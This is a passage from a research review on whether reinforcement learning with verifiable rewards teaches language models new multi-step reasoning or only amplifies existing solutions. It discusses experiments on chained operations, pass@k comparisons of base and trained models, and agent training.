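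*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* pretrained a similar model on worked solutions to easier problems and found that further training worked better when it included easy problems. On problems of complexity 20, the model reached 43% after training only on complexity 20, 85% after training on an even mixture of complexities 1 to 20, and 79% after training on a mixture that stopped at 17.

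Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining a new setting requires. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 20 operations about animals in a zoo, but only on two-operation problems about teachers in a school. They then trained it with GRPO on problems of all depths in both settings. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve the deeper ones. With 1%, it improved even on those with 20 operations. One percent is still roughly 100 million tokens, and pretraining had already included deep compositions in the zoo setting, so the model mainly had to transfer that skill.

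Transfer to greater depth also depends on the kind of reasoning. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 107-million-parameter model on stories about objects that change hands. The pretraining stories were one to four events deep and had few distractions, while the test stories were up to ten events deep, with more people and unrelated events. Some questions were about an object's final state, and others were about a missing earlier event.

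GRPO raised pass@128 when the model worked forward from events to a final state, even at combinations of depth and distraction that the model had not trained on. When the model had to reconstruct a missing event, its pass@128 outside the trained combinations fell below the pretrained model's on average. Part of this difference may come from the training data, which contained more than twice as many forward questions as reconstruction questions. Zhu and colleagues gave most of the reward for a correct written solution, and only when the final answer was right, so their results are weaker evidence about pure outcome rewards.

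### Whole solutions in the pretraining data

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small Transformers from scratch to compute parity, meaning whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Most pretraining sequences gave only the answer, but a few included the full procedure. For long strings, next-token prediction alone did not teach the model to solve new examples, but adding reinforcement learning did. Since the data already contained complete demonstrations, reinforcement learning could help by making the model produce the long answers more often.

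*Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer data. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern of output from the mixture and largely eliminated the others. Training on grade-school problems also improved scores on harder mathematics.

These findings are compatible with those of Abdulsalam and Zhang. In the parity and *Echo Chamber* experiments, reinforcement learning could improve results by selecting among ways of answering that were already in the pretraining data. But the rewriting model had no demonstrations of merged steps, and the model trained on word problems had no examples with more than ten operations.

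## Experiments that train the single steps and withhold the whole

If models fail at long chains only because their single steps are unreliable, training on single steps should be enough to make the chains succeed. Two studies from 2026 tested this and seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations, and the models could then solve many chains they had never completed before. Qu trained models until they performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but they still completed no chains.

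### Single operations in four algebras

Each training problem in the study by Wang and colleagues gives two elements of an artificial algebra, and the model has to combine them into one. There are four algebras:

- In Encrypted History, an element is a move along a line, with its length in base 7 and letters for digits. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they give BACK(ec), or 30 steps back.
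- In Enigma, an element is a group of three letters, and the model adds them position by position, starting again at A after Z. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B.
- In Knitting, an element is a string of stitches, and a capital letter undoes the same letter in lower case. Joining "kp" and "PK" therefore leaves an empty string.
- In Rubik's Cube, an element is a sequence of turns that the model must shorten by fixed rules. A quarter turn followed by a half turn of the same face becomes a quarter turn the other way.

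The notation is unfamiliar, but the mathematics underneath is standard.

The training set had 3,200 single-operation problems for each algebra. Each of the 800 test problems chained two to five operations within one algebra. The researchers used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and developers had already tuned at least five of them to follow instructions. Answers could run to 8,192 tokens, so the models had room to write out every step. GRPO made one pass through the training problems with eight attempts at each, or about 102,000 attempts across all the algebras.

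Wang and colleagues sorted the test problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts. A problem was "null" if the model never solved it, which by the rule of three puts its success probability below about 2.3%. It was "feasible" if the model solved it in at least one in eight attempts (12.5%). They called the rest "transitional".

After GRPO, 22.6% of the null problems had become feasible, and the mean success rate on those was about 60%. Luck cannot explain this jump, because a model with a true success rate of 2.3% on a problem has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the required 16 successes in 128 attempts. The other 77.4% of the problems stayed below 12.5%, so the mean over all the null problems was between 14% and 23%.

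The researchers explain the jump with the earlier five-step task. If training raises the accuracy of each step from 30% to 70%, the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.24% to 16.8%, and the task goes from null to feasible. At a success rate of 0.24%, 128 attempts will usually, but not always, all fail. The null group may therefore include many problems that a model solves once in a few hundred attempts. The experiment shows that practicing single steps can make uncommon successes common, but it is weak evidence about chains that succeed once in a million attempts.

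### Comparing whole chains with their steps

To check whether step success explains chain success, Wang and colleagues split each test chain into its steps and gave the model each step separately, with the correct intermediate result as input. This avoids a weakness of the comparison for nested string functions, where later functions received longer strings than the model had practiced on. The product of the step success rates correlated with the success rate on the whole chain, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

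At a correlation of 0.96, the product accounts for about 92% of the variation in chain success, but at 0.69 it accounts for only 48%. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the product predicts the right success rate. If a model completed every chain half as often as the product predicts, the correlation would still be 1. These figures therefore don't justify the researchers' conclusion that step success strictly governs chain success.

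Before training, some of the Llama and Gemma models were close to zero on both measures. The average reward on single operations also started near zero and rose sharply. Some of this rise may have come from learning conventions for writing answers, because the checker accepts only an exact match. In Rubik's Cube, for example, a model has to write a turn of the right face before a turn of the left face, although the order makes no difference to the cube. A model that learned such conventions from single operations would also improve on chains.

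GRPO also made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on a noticeable group of single steps that they had performed well, while the Qwen models lost little accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the training objective, which rewards a higher average even if some skills decline. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, since a step that a model already performs perfectly can only stay the same or get worse.

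Such losses affect chains more than they affect average accuracy. Suppose a chain uses three operations with 70% accuracy and one with 90%. Training raises the three to 95% but lowers the fourth to 20%. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 76%, but the chance of completing the chain drops from 31% to 17%.

### Two operations on five-digit strings

Qu used only two operations. F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying G and then F to 27415 gives 57415 and then 74155. Applying F first gives 74152 and then 04152. Every test problem chains two to four operations and includes both F and G. A correct final answer earns a reward only if every intermediate string is also correct.

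Copies of three small models first received different supervised training. Some learned only F, and others learned both F and G. Some then also trained on 100 or 300 worked chains. Finally, every copy went through the same GRPO procedure of 150 updates, which rewarded complete chains. The table shows the success rate per attempt on 150 test chains before and after GRPO. The figures after GRPO are averages over three runs.

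| Practice before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 chains | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 chains | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

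The models that had practiced F and G separately performed both with nearly 100% accuracy, but none completed a single chain, even with 64 attempts at each. If their accuracy on F and G had carried over, they would have completed almost every chain. Both Qwen models still completed none after GRPO.

Gemma could learn from the 6 of the 2,000 training chains that it had occasionally solved. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. The checker verifies every intermediate string, so these successes were not lucky guesses.

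Gemma probably learned unevenly. Its success rate after GRPO was 47.6% with one attempt and only 50.0% with 64, so either it solved some chains almost every time and others almost never, or some training runs succeeded and others failed. Only 22 sequences of two to four operations include both F and G, so a model could learn some of them without learning to follow arbitrary lists of operations. The averages in the table do not rule this out.

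After 100 worked chains, GRPO improved all three models that had practiced both operations. The same 100 chains did not help the models that had practiced only F. After 300 worked chains and before GRPO, Qwen3 completed 75% of the test chains if it had practiced G separately and 0.3% if it had not. Practicing single steps therefore helped a lot, but only when combined with examples of chains.

As with the string functions, supervised training on single operations may have taught the models to stop after one operation. It also included no examples of how to write the intermediate strings that the checker requires. The earliest models in Qu's table had already received this training, so the table does not show whether the original models could have followed a list of the two operations with their rules spelled out.

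### Two axes and three regimes

Qu uses two measurements to predict what reinforcement learning will do. Full-solution support is how readily complete solutions turn up within a feasible number of samples. Atomic primitive coverage is the model's accuracy on whichever primitive it performs least reliably, when a researcher supplies the input and names the operation. Together they define three regimes:

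- In the amplification regime, both are high, and reinforcement learning makes existing successes more frequent.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model performs the primitives well but rarely or never produces a complete solution. If successes are too rare for training to find, the model needs worked chains, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps.
- In the acquisition-limited regime, both are low, and the model first needs to learn the missing primitives.

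A model can also appear to solve whole problems while failing on the primitives. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurement is flawed. For example, the model may be solving the problem in a way the researcher did not expect.

Full-solution support predicted nearly every outcome. Nine of the 18 combinations of model and practice had solved at least one test chain before GRPO, and all nine improved. Among the other nine, only Gemma improved. Primitive coverage was a less useful predictor, since the models that had seen G only inside 300 chains improved even though they failed on G alone. Qu acknowledges that the results do not yet show that coverage improves a prediction based on support.

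Coverage also ignores the length of the chain, because it uses the accuracy of the weakest primitive instead of multiplying the accuracies of all the steps. The composition-limited regime can therefore include models with very different problems. A model that performs every step with 90% accuracy has a coverage of 90% but completes a 40-step chain only 1.5% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step would increase the completion rate to 67%. Qu's models already performed both operations almost perfectly, so further practice on single steps could hardly have helped them.

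### Why single-step practice helped in only one study

Let c be the probability that a model attempts the right operations in the right order and passes each result to the next operation. This is the plan factor from the earlier formula, so the chance of success is c times the product of the step accuracies. More accurate steps raise the product but do not necessarily change c.

Suppose practice raises the accuracy of each step from 60% to 90%. The product of the step accuracies for a four-step chain then rises about fivefold, from 13% to 66%. If c is 80%, the success rate on the chain rises from 10% to 52%. If c is one in 20,000, the success rate also rises about fivefold, but only from one in 154,000 to one in 30,000, and a researcher who drew a thousand samples before the practice and a thousand after would probably see no successes in either set. If c is zero, the success rate stays at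 zero.

Wang and colleagues' models probably had a high c from the start. Most were larger than Qu's, and they had not first gone through narrow supervised training. Their chains were also easy to plan. Each repeats one algebra's operation, and the grouping does not affect the result, so a model can join five knitting strings first and cancel the stitches afterward. Qu's chains require a model to switch between two operations in the given order. If this explanation is right, better steps help a model that already chains them but do almost nothing for one that never does. The explanation also fits the string-function experiment, where practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to 90% but barely improved accuracy on nested ones.

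In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) used supervised training to teach Qwen3-4B five operations on strings of Greek letters, such as reversing a string or doubling every letter. Each of the 5,000 training examples had only one operation, but the model completed 91.8% of three-step chains and 22.3% of nine-step chains. The training format helped, because the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations after each step. The prompt also seems to have included a worked example. Without written steps, the model completed 10.9% of three-step chains and 0.7% of nine-step chains, although it also had less room to calculate.

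Accuracy fell more steeply from three steps to nine than it would have if accuracy per step had stayed constant. A score of 91.8% on three steps corresponds to about 97% per step, which would give 77% on nine. When Liang and colleagues instead trained the model on about 1,670 three-step chains, which contain roughly the same number of single steps, it scored 79.3% on nine-step chains. Training on steps within chains therefore worked much better than training on a similar number of isolated steps.

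They also trained models on 4,000 single-step examples and 1,000 chains, leaving one of the five operations out of the chains. These models completed 67% to 87% of nine-step chains, depending on which operation was left out. If the test chains used all five operations at random, about 87% of them included the missing one, so the models must have used an operation in chains after practicing it only in isolation, as the explanation predicts for a model that has learned to chain other operations.

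Training can also make a model better at combining facts while leaving its knowledge of them almost unchanged. Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their questions about historical dates. On questions that combined four facts the model reliably knew, its failure rate fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the reliability of its answers about single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The number of questions was small, but the drop in failures is too large to attribute to better knowledge of the facts.

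The data-structure experiment by He and colleagues supports the explanation only partly. Training on single insertions slightly improved performance on sequences of insertions. When a sequence mixed insertions and deletions, training on single operations helped little or not at all, however often the operation changed. This suggests that switching between operations is a separate skill.

However, the gain on repeated insertions seems too small. The model could probably already chain insertions, so making each one more reliable should have helped considerably. One possible reason is that training was short, with about a fifth as many attempts as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Another is that every insertion makes the data structure larger, so later steps are harder than the ones the model practiced. Step accuracy may also matter less than the explanation requires.

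### How many chains a model needs to see

A model may need few examples to start chaining. In the experiments with invented biographies, Cheng and colleagues found that training on 50 composite questions, with either GRPO or supervised training, significantly improved the model that had practiced the two kinds of fact separately. That model had already practiced chaining, unlike Qu's models, so the 50 examples are not directly comparable with the 100 chains in her experiment.

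A model's own answers can supply the examples, without a stronger model or a human. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) studies a procedure in which a model answers the parts of a larger problem, a rule combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. The combined answer is more accurate than the model's direct answer if errors in the parts and in the combining rule add up to less than the model's error on the whole problem. Qu's models easily meet this condition, since they made almost no errors on single operations and failed on every chain. A short program could prompt such a model for one operation at a time, feed each result into the next, and save the worked chain as a training example.

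*Compositional Self-Improvement* reports that weaker starting models stop improving early on a navigation task because their answers to the parts are unreliable. An invalid combining rule also produces wrong training examples. Suppose the task is to find the length of the longest run of identical letters in a string. The halves "abbb" and "bbba" each contain a run of three, but the whole string contains a run of six. A rule that takes the larger of the two answers would return three, and the training data would never include a correct example of a run longer than those in the parts.

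### How to test the explanation

A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could prepare models that perform single steps with 60% accuracy, give only some of them practice at chaining other operations, and then train them all with GRPO on single steps alone. If step accuracy rises to 90% and c stays the same, success on four-step chains should rise about fivefold in both groups, but only the group that had practiced chaining should reach a high success rate. This test is stricter than a correlation because it checks the predicted size of the improvement. A fair test would have to measure step accuracy on the intermediate results that occur in the chains.

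Qu's two Qwen models that stayed at zero could be tested without further training. A program could give them one operation at a time and carry each result into the next. If they completed nearly every chain, the missing skill would be chaining. If they failed, their accuracy on single operations would have been misleading. Adding one worked chain to the prompt would show whether they needed more training or only an example of the expected answer.

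A further experiment could test the models from Wang and colleagues on chains that mix different operations on the same elements. If the models' success depended on repeating one operation, they should complete these chains less often than the product of their accuracies on the individual steps predicts.

The explanation would be wrong if practice on single steps alone often made chains reliable in models that had never attempted them correctly. It would also be wrong if a model that already chained its steps correctly became much better at every step, including on the inputs that occur in chains, but completed no more of them. The small gain on repeated insertions could be such a case, but checking this would require measuring step accuracy inside the sequences.

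## Large-sample comparisons of released models before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that RLVR only amplifies what a base model can already do comes from ordinary benchmarks, not artificial tasks. Yue and colleagues sampled base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 times per problem and counted the problems each model solved at least once. The study won a Best Paper Runner-up Award at NeurIPS 2025.

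The mathematics comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The SimpleRL project had trained each of these with GRPO on GSM8K and the MATH training set. The comparisons also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for high AIME scores. Similar comparisons covered programming problems and mathematics problems with images. Each model produced 128 samples per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC, two small competition sets.

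The RLVR-trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples. On AIME, RLVR gave a lead of nearly 30 points with one sample, which also became a deficit as the number of samples grew.

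The lists of solved problems agree with the curves. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model solved one that the starting model did not.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it during training. The table gives its scores on 821 similar problems that it had not trained on.

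| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at one sample came in the first 150 updates, and most of the loss at 256 samples came later. But the base model overtakes the trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Models trained with three of the six algorithms scored 69.2% to 69.7% at 256 samples on these problems, level with the base model or slightly above it.

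### Lucky guesses and distillation

Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation for base models catching up. Besides the AIME check described earlier, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is unlikely to succeed because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

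*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this. It counts a sample as a success only if an automatic check accepts both the reasoning and the answer. By this measure, DAPO-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that it fell behind on AIME when only the answer counted. Careful reading by people covers only a small number of solutions, while the automatic check covers all of them but makes mistakes. Guessing probably explains part of the base model's lead on AIME at large k, but it can't explain the programming results.

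Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that RLVR cannot. It certainly supplies information that the smaller model would rarely sample on its own. But DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model that had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show where those patterns first came from.

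### Problems gained and lost

A pass@k curve gives only totals. Wu and colleagues sorted every question by whether only the base model, only the trained model, both or neither solved it. They drew more samples, 4,096 or 8,192 for most mathematics comparisons and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks.

In the six main comparisons, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models still solved 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models had solved. Each trained model lost more questions than it gained. The second version of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained for unusually long, had the largest turnover. It solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that its base model solved.

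The base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions before training, so it could lose about three times as many as it could gain. The table therefore gives Wu and colleagues' counts of lost questions as a share of those 2,563, and their counts of gained questions as a share of the other 841.

| Trained model | Solved by base model | Of these, lost | Not solved by base model | Of these, gained |
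|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,563 | 175 (6.8%) | 841 | 48 (5.7%) |
| AceReason-7B | 2,771 | 56 (2.0%) | 633 | 28 (4.4%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,771 | 86 (3.1%) | 633 | 26 (4.1%) |
| AceReason-14B | 2,441 | 23 (0.9%) | 509 | 8 (1.6%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2,497 | 23 (0.9%) | 453 | 16 (3.5%) |

In four of these five comparisons, an unsolved question was more likely to become solvable than a solved one was to be lost. There were still net losses, partly because the base model had left few questions unsolved on some benchmarks. Measuring gains against the number of unsolved questions also removes an apparent difference between subjects. Wu and colleagues note that newly solved questions made up 3.6% of ProRL's successes outside mathematics but only 0.7% in mathematics. As a share of the questions the base model had left unsolved, the gains were 5.5% outside mathematics and 6.6%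 in mathematics.

Some of the turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 samples will contain a success 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would often differ in whether they include a correct answer. But chance adds equal numbers of gains and losses, so it cannot explain a ratio of 175 to 48.

The AIME figures need more caution. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024 and the first version of ProRL solved 25. But with that many attempts, a program that picked AIME answers at random would solve nearly all 30. A model that spreads its wrong answers widely therefore has an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes can matter when a model gets many attempts.

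A task about counting animals' legs shows the usual pattern in an extreme form. With one attempt per question, ProRL solved 28% and the base model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved only 30%, while the base model solved 40%. The trained model solved some questions almost every time and the rest almost never, so extra attempts hardly helped it.

### ProRL and longer training

*ProRL* reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports tasks on which the base model failed no matter how many samples were drawn, while the trained model solved every problem, and it argues that reinforcement learning finds new solutions if it runs long enough on unfamiliar tasks. The training included several measures to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model used in the KL penalty. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) takes the result to mean that the amplification view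 holds only for the training lengths and methods that researchers have tested.

Wu and colleagues deliberately included puzzles that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the base model. Given enough attempts, the base model solved every problem in nine kinds of puzzle. In hard graph coloring, for example, where adjacent points of a network must get different colors, ProRL solved 96% of the problems in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds, including coloring graphs with 20 points, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

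ProRL's claim is therefore too strong for many of its tasks, since a base model that fails in a few hundred samples may succeed in a few thousand. The claim is better supported on the three remaining tasks, although the base model might catch up there too with even more samples.

More training does not always help. When Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a similar 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 updates. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress stalled after thousands of updates and that the model sometimes got worse.

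### Solutions lost at the first step

After training, a model may stop solving a problem because it can no longer carry out the solution or because it no longer starts on it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) separated these two possibilities using Countdown puzzles, for which a program can list every valid solution. They grouped the solutions by "entrance", meaning the first number and the first operation. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one entrance is "4 ×".

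They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives, and drew 320 samples for each of 150 puzzles at several points in training.

| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Whether training widened or narrowed the model's range depends on which earlier checkpoint is the baseline. The final model solves more puzzles than the untrained model at every k, but far fewer at k = 256 than the model after 50 updates. The untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format, so much of the early improvement may have come from learning the format, and Zhou and Li measure the decline from update 50.

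After update 50, the model became much less likely to begin alternative solutions. For a fixed set of valid solutions, the log-probability of the opening fell by 4.50 nats per token between updates 25 and 275, compared with only 0.28 for the remaining steps. When the researchers supplied the first number and operation, the model's success rate on the chosen kind of solution rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model had used 28 openings at update 50 that it never used in 320 samples at update 275. When given those openings at update 275, it completed 52.9% of its attempts, compared with 47.5% at update 50.

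Pass@k can therefore fall even as a model becomes more skilled. The final model was better at completing solutions from a given opening, but it tried fewer openings. If the opening it sampled most often did not lead to a solution, further samples mostly repeated the same mistake. Mixing some of its weights with those from update 50 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1.

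Raising the temperature is not an adequate remedy. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as varied, token by token, as the base model's, but it still fell behind the base model at large k. More varied wording also does not guarantee more varied solutions. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's next-token probabilities became more spread out on average, while its final answers became more concentrated.

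Countdown solutions have only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation after the entrance. Zhou and Li found that on longer problems, carrying out the solution becomes a second obstacle. When they gave trained models a first calculation that only the base model had used, the models finished correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on the harder MATH500. For a deep composition, the entrance may be only the first of many places where the model can go wrong.

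The narrowing also varies between models. In Zhou and Li's tests, SimpleRL training raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B on six benchmarks from 37.9% to 51.0% but left pass@64 at about 76%. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions and on comparisons between answers, RLVR raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%.

### Does the order of training matter?

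Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to copies saved at different points in pretraining. On GSM8K, this raised both pass@1 and pass@32. For a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When the researchers first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions to the same problems, GRPO raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that RLVR narrows a model's range only after supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the model has already learned how to solve those problems from the fine-tuning.

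The experiment supports a weaker claim. Thirty-two samples are few for this question, since the curves in Yue and colleagues' study often crossed only at tens or hundreds of samples. Those curves also crossed for Qwen and Llama models that went straight from pretraining to GRPO, which contradicts the idea that fine-tuning is necessary. Qwen's pretraining data may have included enough worked solutions to have the same effect as fine-tuning, but nobody outside the company can check. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues left these out of the main results.

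The results on harder problems fit the view that reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. Direct GRPO worked less well on MATH. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining considerably increased the gains from GRPO. Making the model four times larger raised scores both before and after GRPO but did not increase the gain.

*AuXSpec* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 27-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 samples, compared with 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. The starting model was still improving with more samples, but successive doublings added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If the gains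 keep shrinking at about the same rate, it would level off near 91%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the familiar crossing of pass@k curves for Qwen3-14B after 200 updates and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. The model's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. These scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing training problems near the limit of the model's ability made more problems solvable within 256 samples than ordinary RLVR did, as one would expect from the theorems on mixed depths.

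### Agents and tasks with several turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that their result might not extend to agents that act, observe the outcome and act again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool. Some of their questions require two searches in sequence. For instance, the agent must find the name of a film's director before it can search for the director's nationality.

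With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the agent trained with GRPO solved 81 and the base model 77. The gap had widened as the number of attempts increased. But it consists of five questions gained and one lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On 100 mathematics problems that the training had not covered, the agent gained three and lost three, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The contrast with imitation is clearer, since training on expert solutions to the same 200 problems lowered the number of chained questions solved to 73.

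Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that agents trained with GRPO continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew, on tasks that included programming and database queries. Placed in the same situation as the base model, the trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in a navigation game, so the improvement did not come from better single steps. After a deliberately inserted mistake, the trained agent chose the better action about two-thirds of the time, and it completed the programming task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

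In terms of the product formula with repairs, training raised r, the chance of recovering from an error, but not q, the chance of getting a step right the first time. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had only a few turns, because recovery takes extra turns.

The same study comes close to measuring a deep composition's probability in a realistic task. In computer-terminal tasks, the base model assigned the trained agent's actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But over a complete successful run, the trained agent assigned its own output a probability about e^228, or 10^99, times higher than the base model did. For successful runs by the base model, the ratio was only about e^26. Zhu and colleagues infer that training makes long sequences of individually plausible actions more reliable. This may be right, but the ratio also depends on how the written reasoning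 is worded, and the probability of one text is weak evidence of the base model's overall chance of success.

Results differ on tasks that don't require a chain of steps. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling facts with up to 64 attempts, but the gap between the models before and after training consistently narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. A fact is either stored or not, so training has little to compose.

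### How an average can hide a new ability

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) writes a benchmark's pass@k as an average over problems. This average can favor the base model even if training has made a practically impossible problem easy. Suppose a benchmark contains three variants of a shallow problem and one deep problem. The base model solves each shallow variant 10% of the time and the deep problem once in a billion attempts. After training, the model always solves the deep problem but solves each shallow variant only 0.1% of the time, because it now tries its new method on every problem.

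| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow problem, base model | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| Shallow problem, trained model | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Deep problem, base model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep problem, trained model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Benchmark average, base model | 7.5% | 49% | 75% |
| Benchmark average, trained model | 25% | 26% | 32% |

The trained model leads at k = 1 and trails badly at k = 100. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that training had sharpened the model and taught it nothing, although it raised the success rate on the deep problem from one in a billion to 100%. This reversal requires the shallow problem to have more weight than the deep one. With equal weights, the base model would average at most about 50% and the trained model at least 50%.

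A crossing therefore means that losses outnumber gains at that sampling budget, though there can still be gains. The second version of ProRL had 48 gains and 175 losses among 3,404 questions, a net loss of 3.7 percentage points. A table of gains and losses for each problem avoids this difficulty, as does the measure proposed in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability. The paper's analysis shows that pass@k at large k depends mostly on whether a model has any chance of solving a problem, and very little on how reliably it does so.

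The example shows what averages can conceal, but it does not show what usually happens. In Yue and colleagues' lists of individual problems, the trained model solved no AIME problems that the base model had not, and only one such programming problem. In those models, RLVR mostly amplified solutions that the base models could already produce.

### What benchmarks reveal about depth

Problems that the base model never solves are the most informative about deep compositions, but ordinary benchmarks contain few of them. These benchmarks also don't label problems by depth. A ten-step problem may be close to a single step for a model that has seen its solution, and the pretraining data of Qwen and Llama are not public, so outside researchers can't search them for solutions. When a base model solves a hard competition problem after 500 attempts, it may have chained ten steps or partly recalled a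 similar solution.

Sampling budgets also limit what the comparisons can show. A model that fails a problem 16,384 times could still have a success probability as high as about 0.02%, or one in 5,500. The problems solved only after ProRL training may have had a success probability of one in 10,000 before it, or one in a trillion. The comparisons can therefore show that a problem was out of reach at a stated budget, but they cannot confirm the exponential decline that the product formula predicts. Qu proposes collecting reference solutions from people or stronger models and dividing them into steps before looking at the effect of training. Researchers could then at least report gains and losses by approximate depth.

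Most of the runs were also small. Yue and colleagues' own training lasted 450 updates on 2,000 problems, whereas *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for one released model, using thousands of GPUs. Results from small runs may not hold for larger ones, because longer training gives a model more opportunity both to build on its first successes and to lose alternatives.

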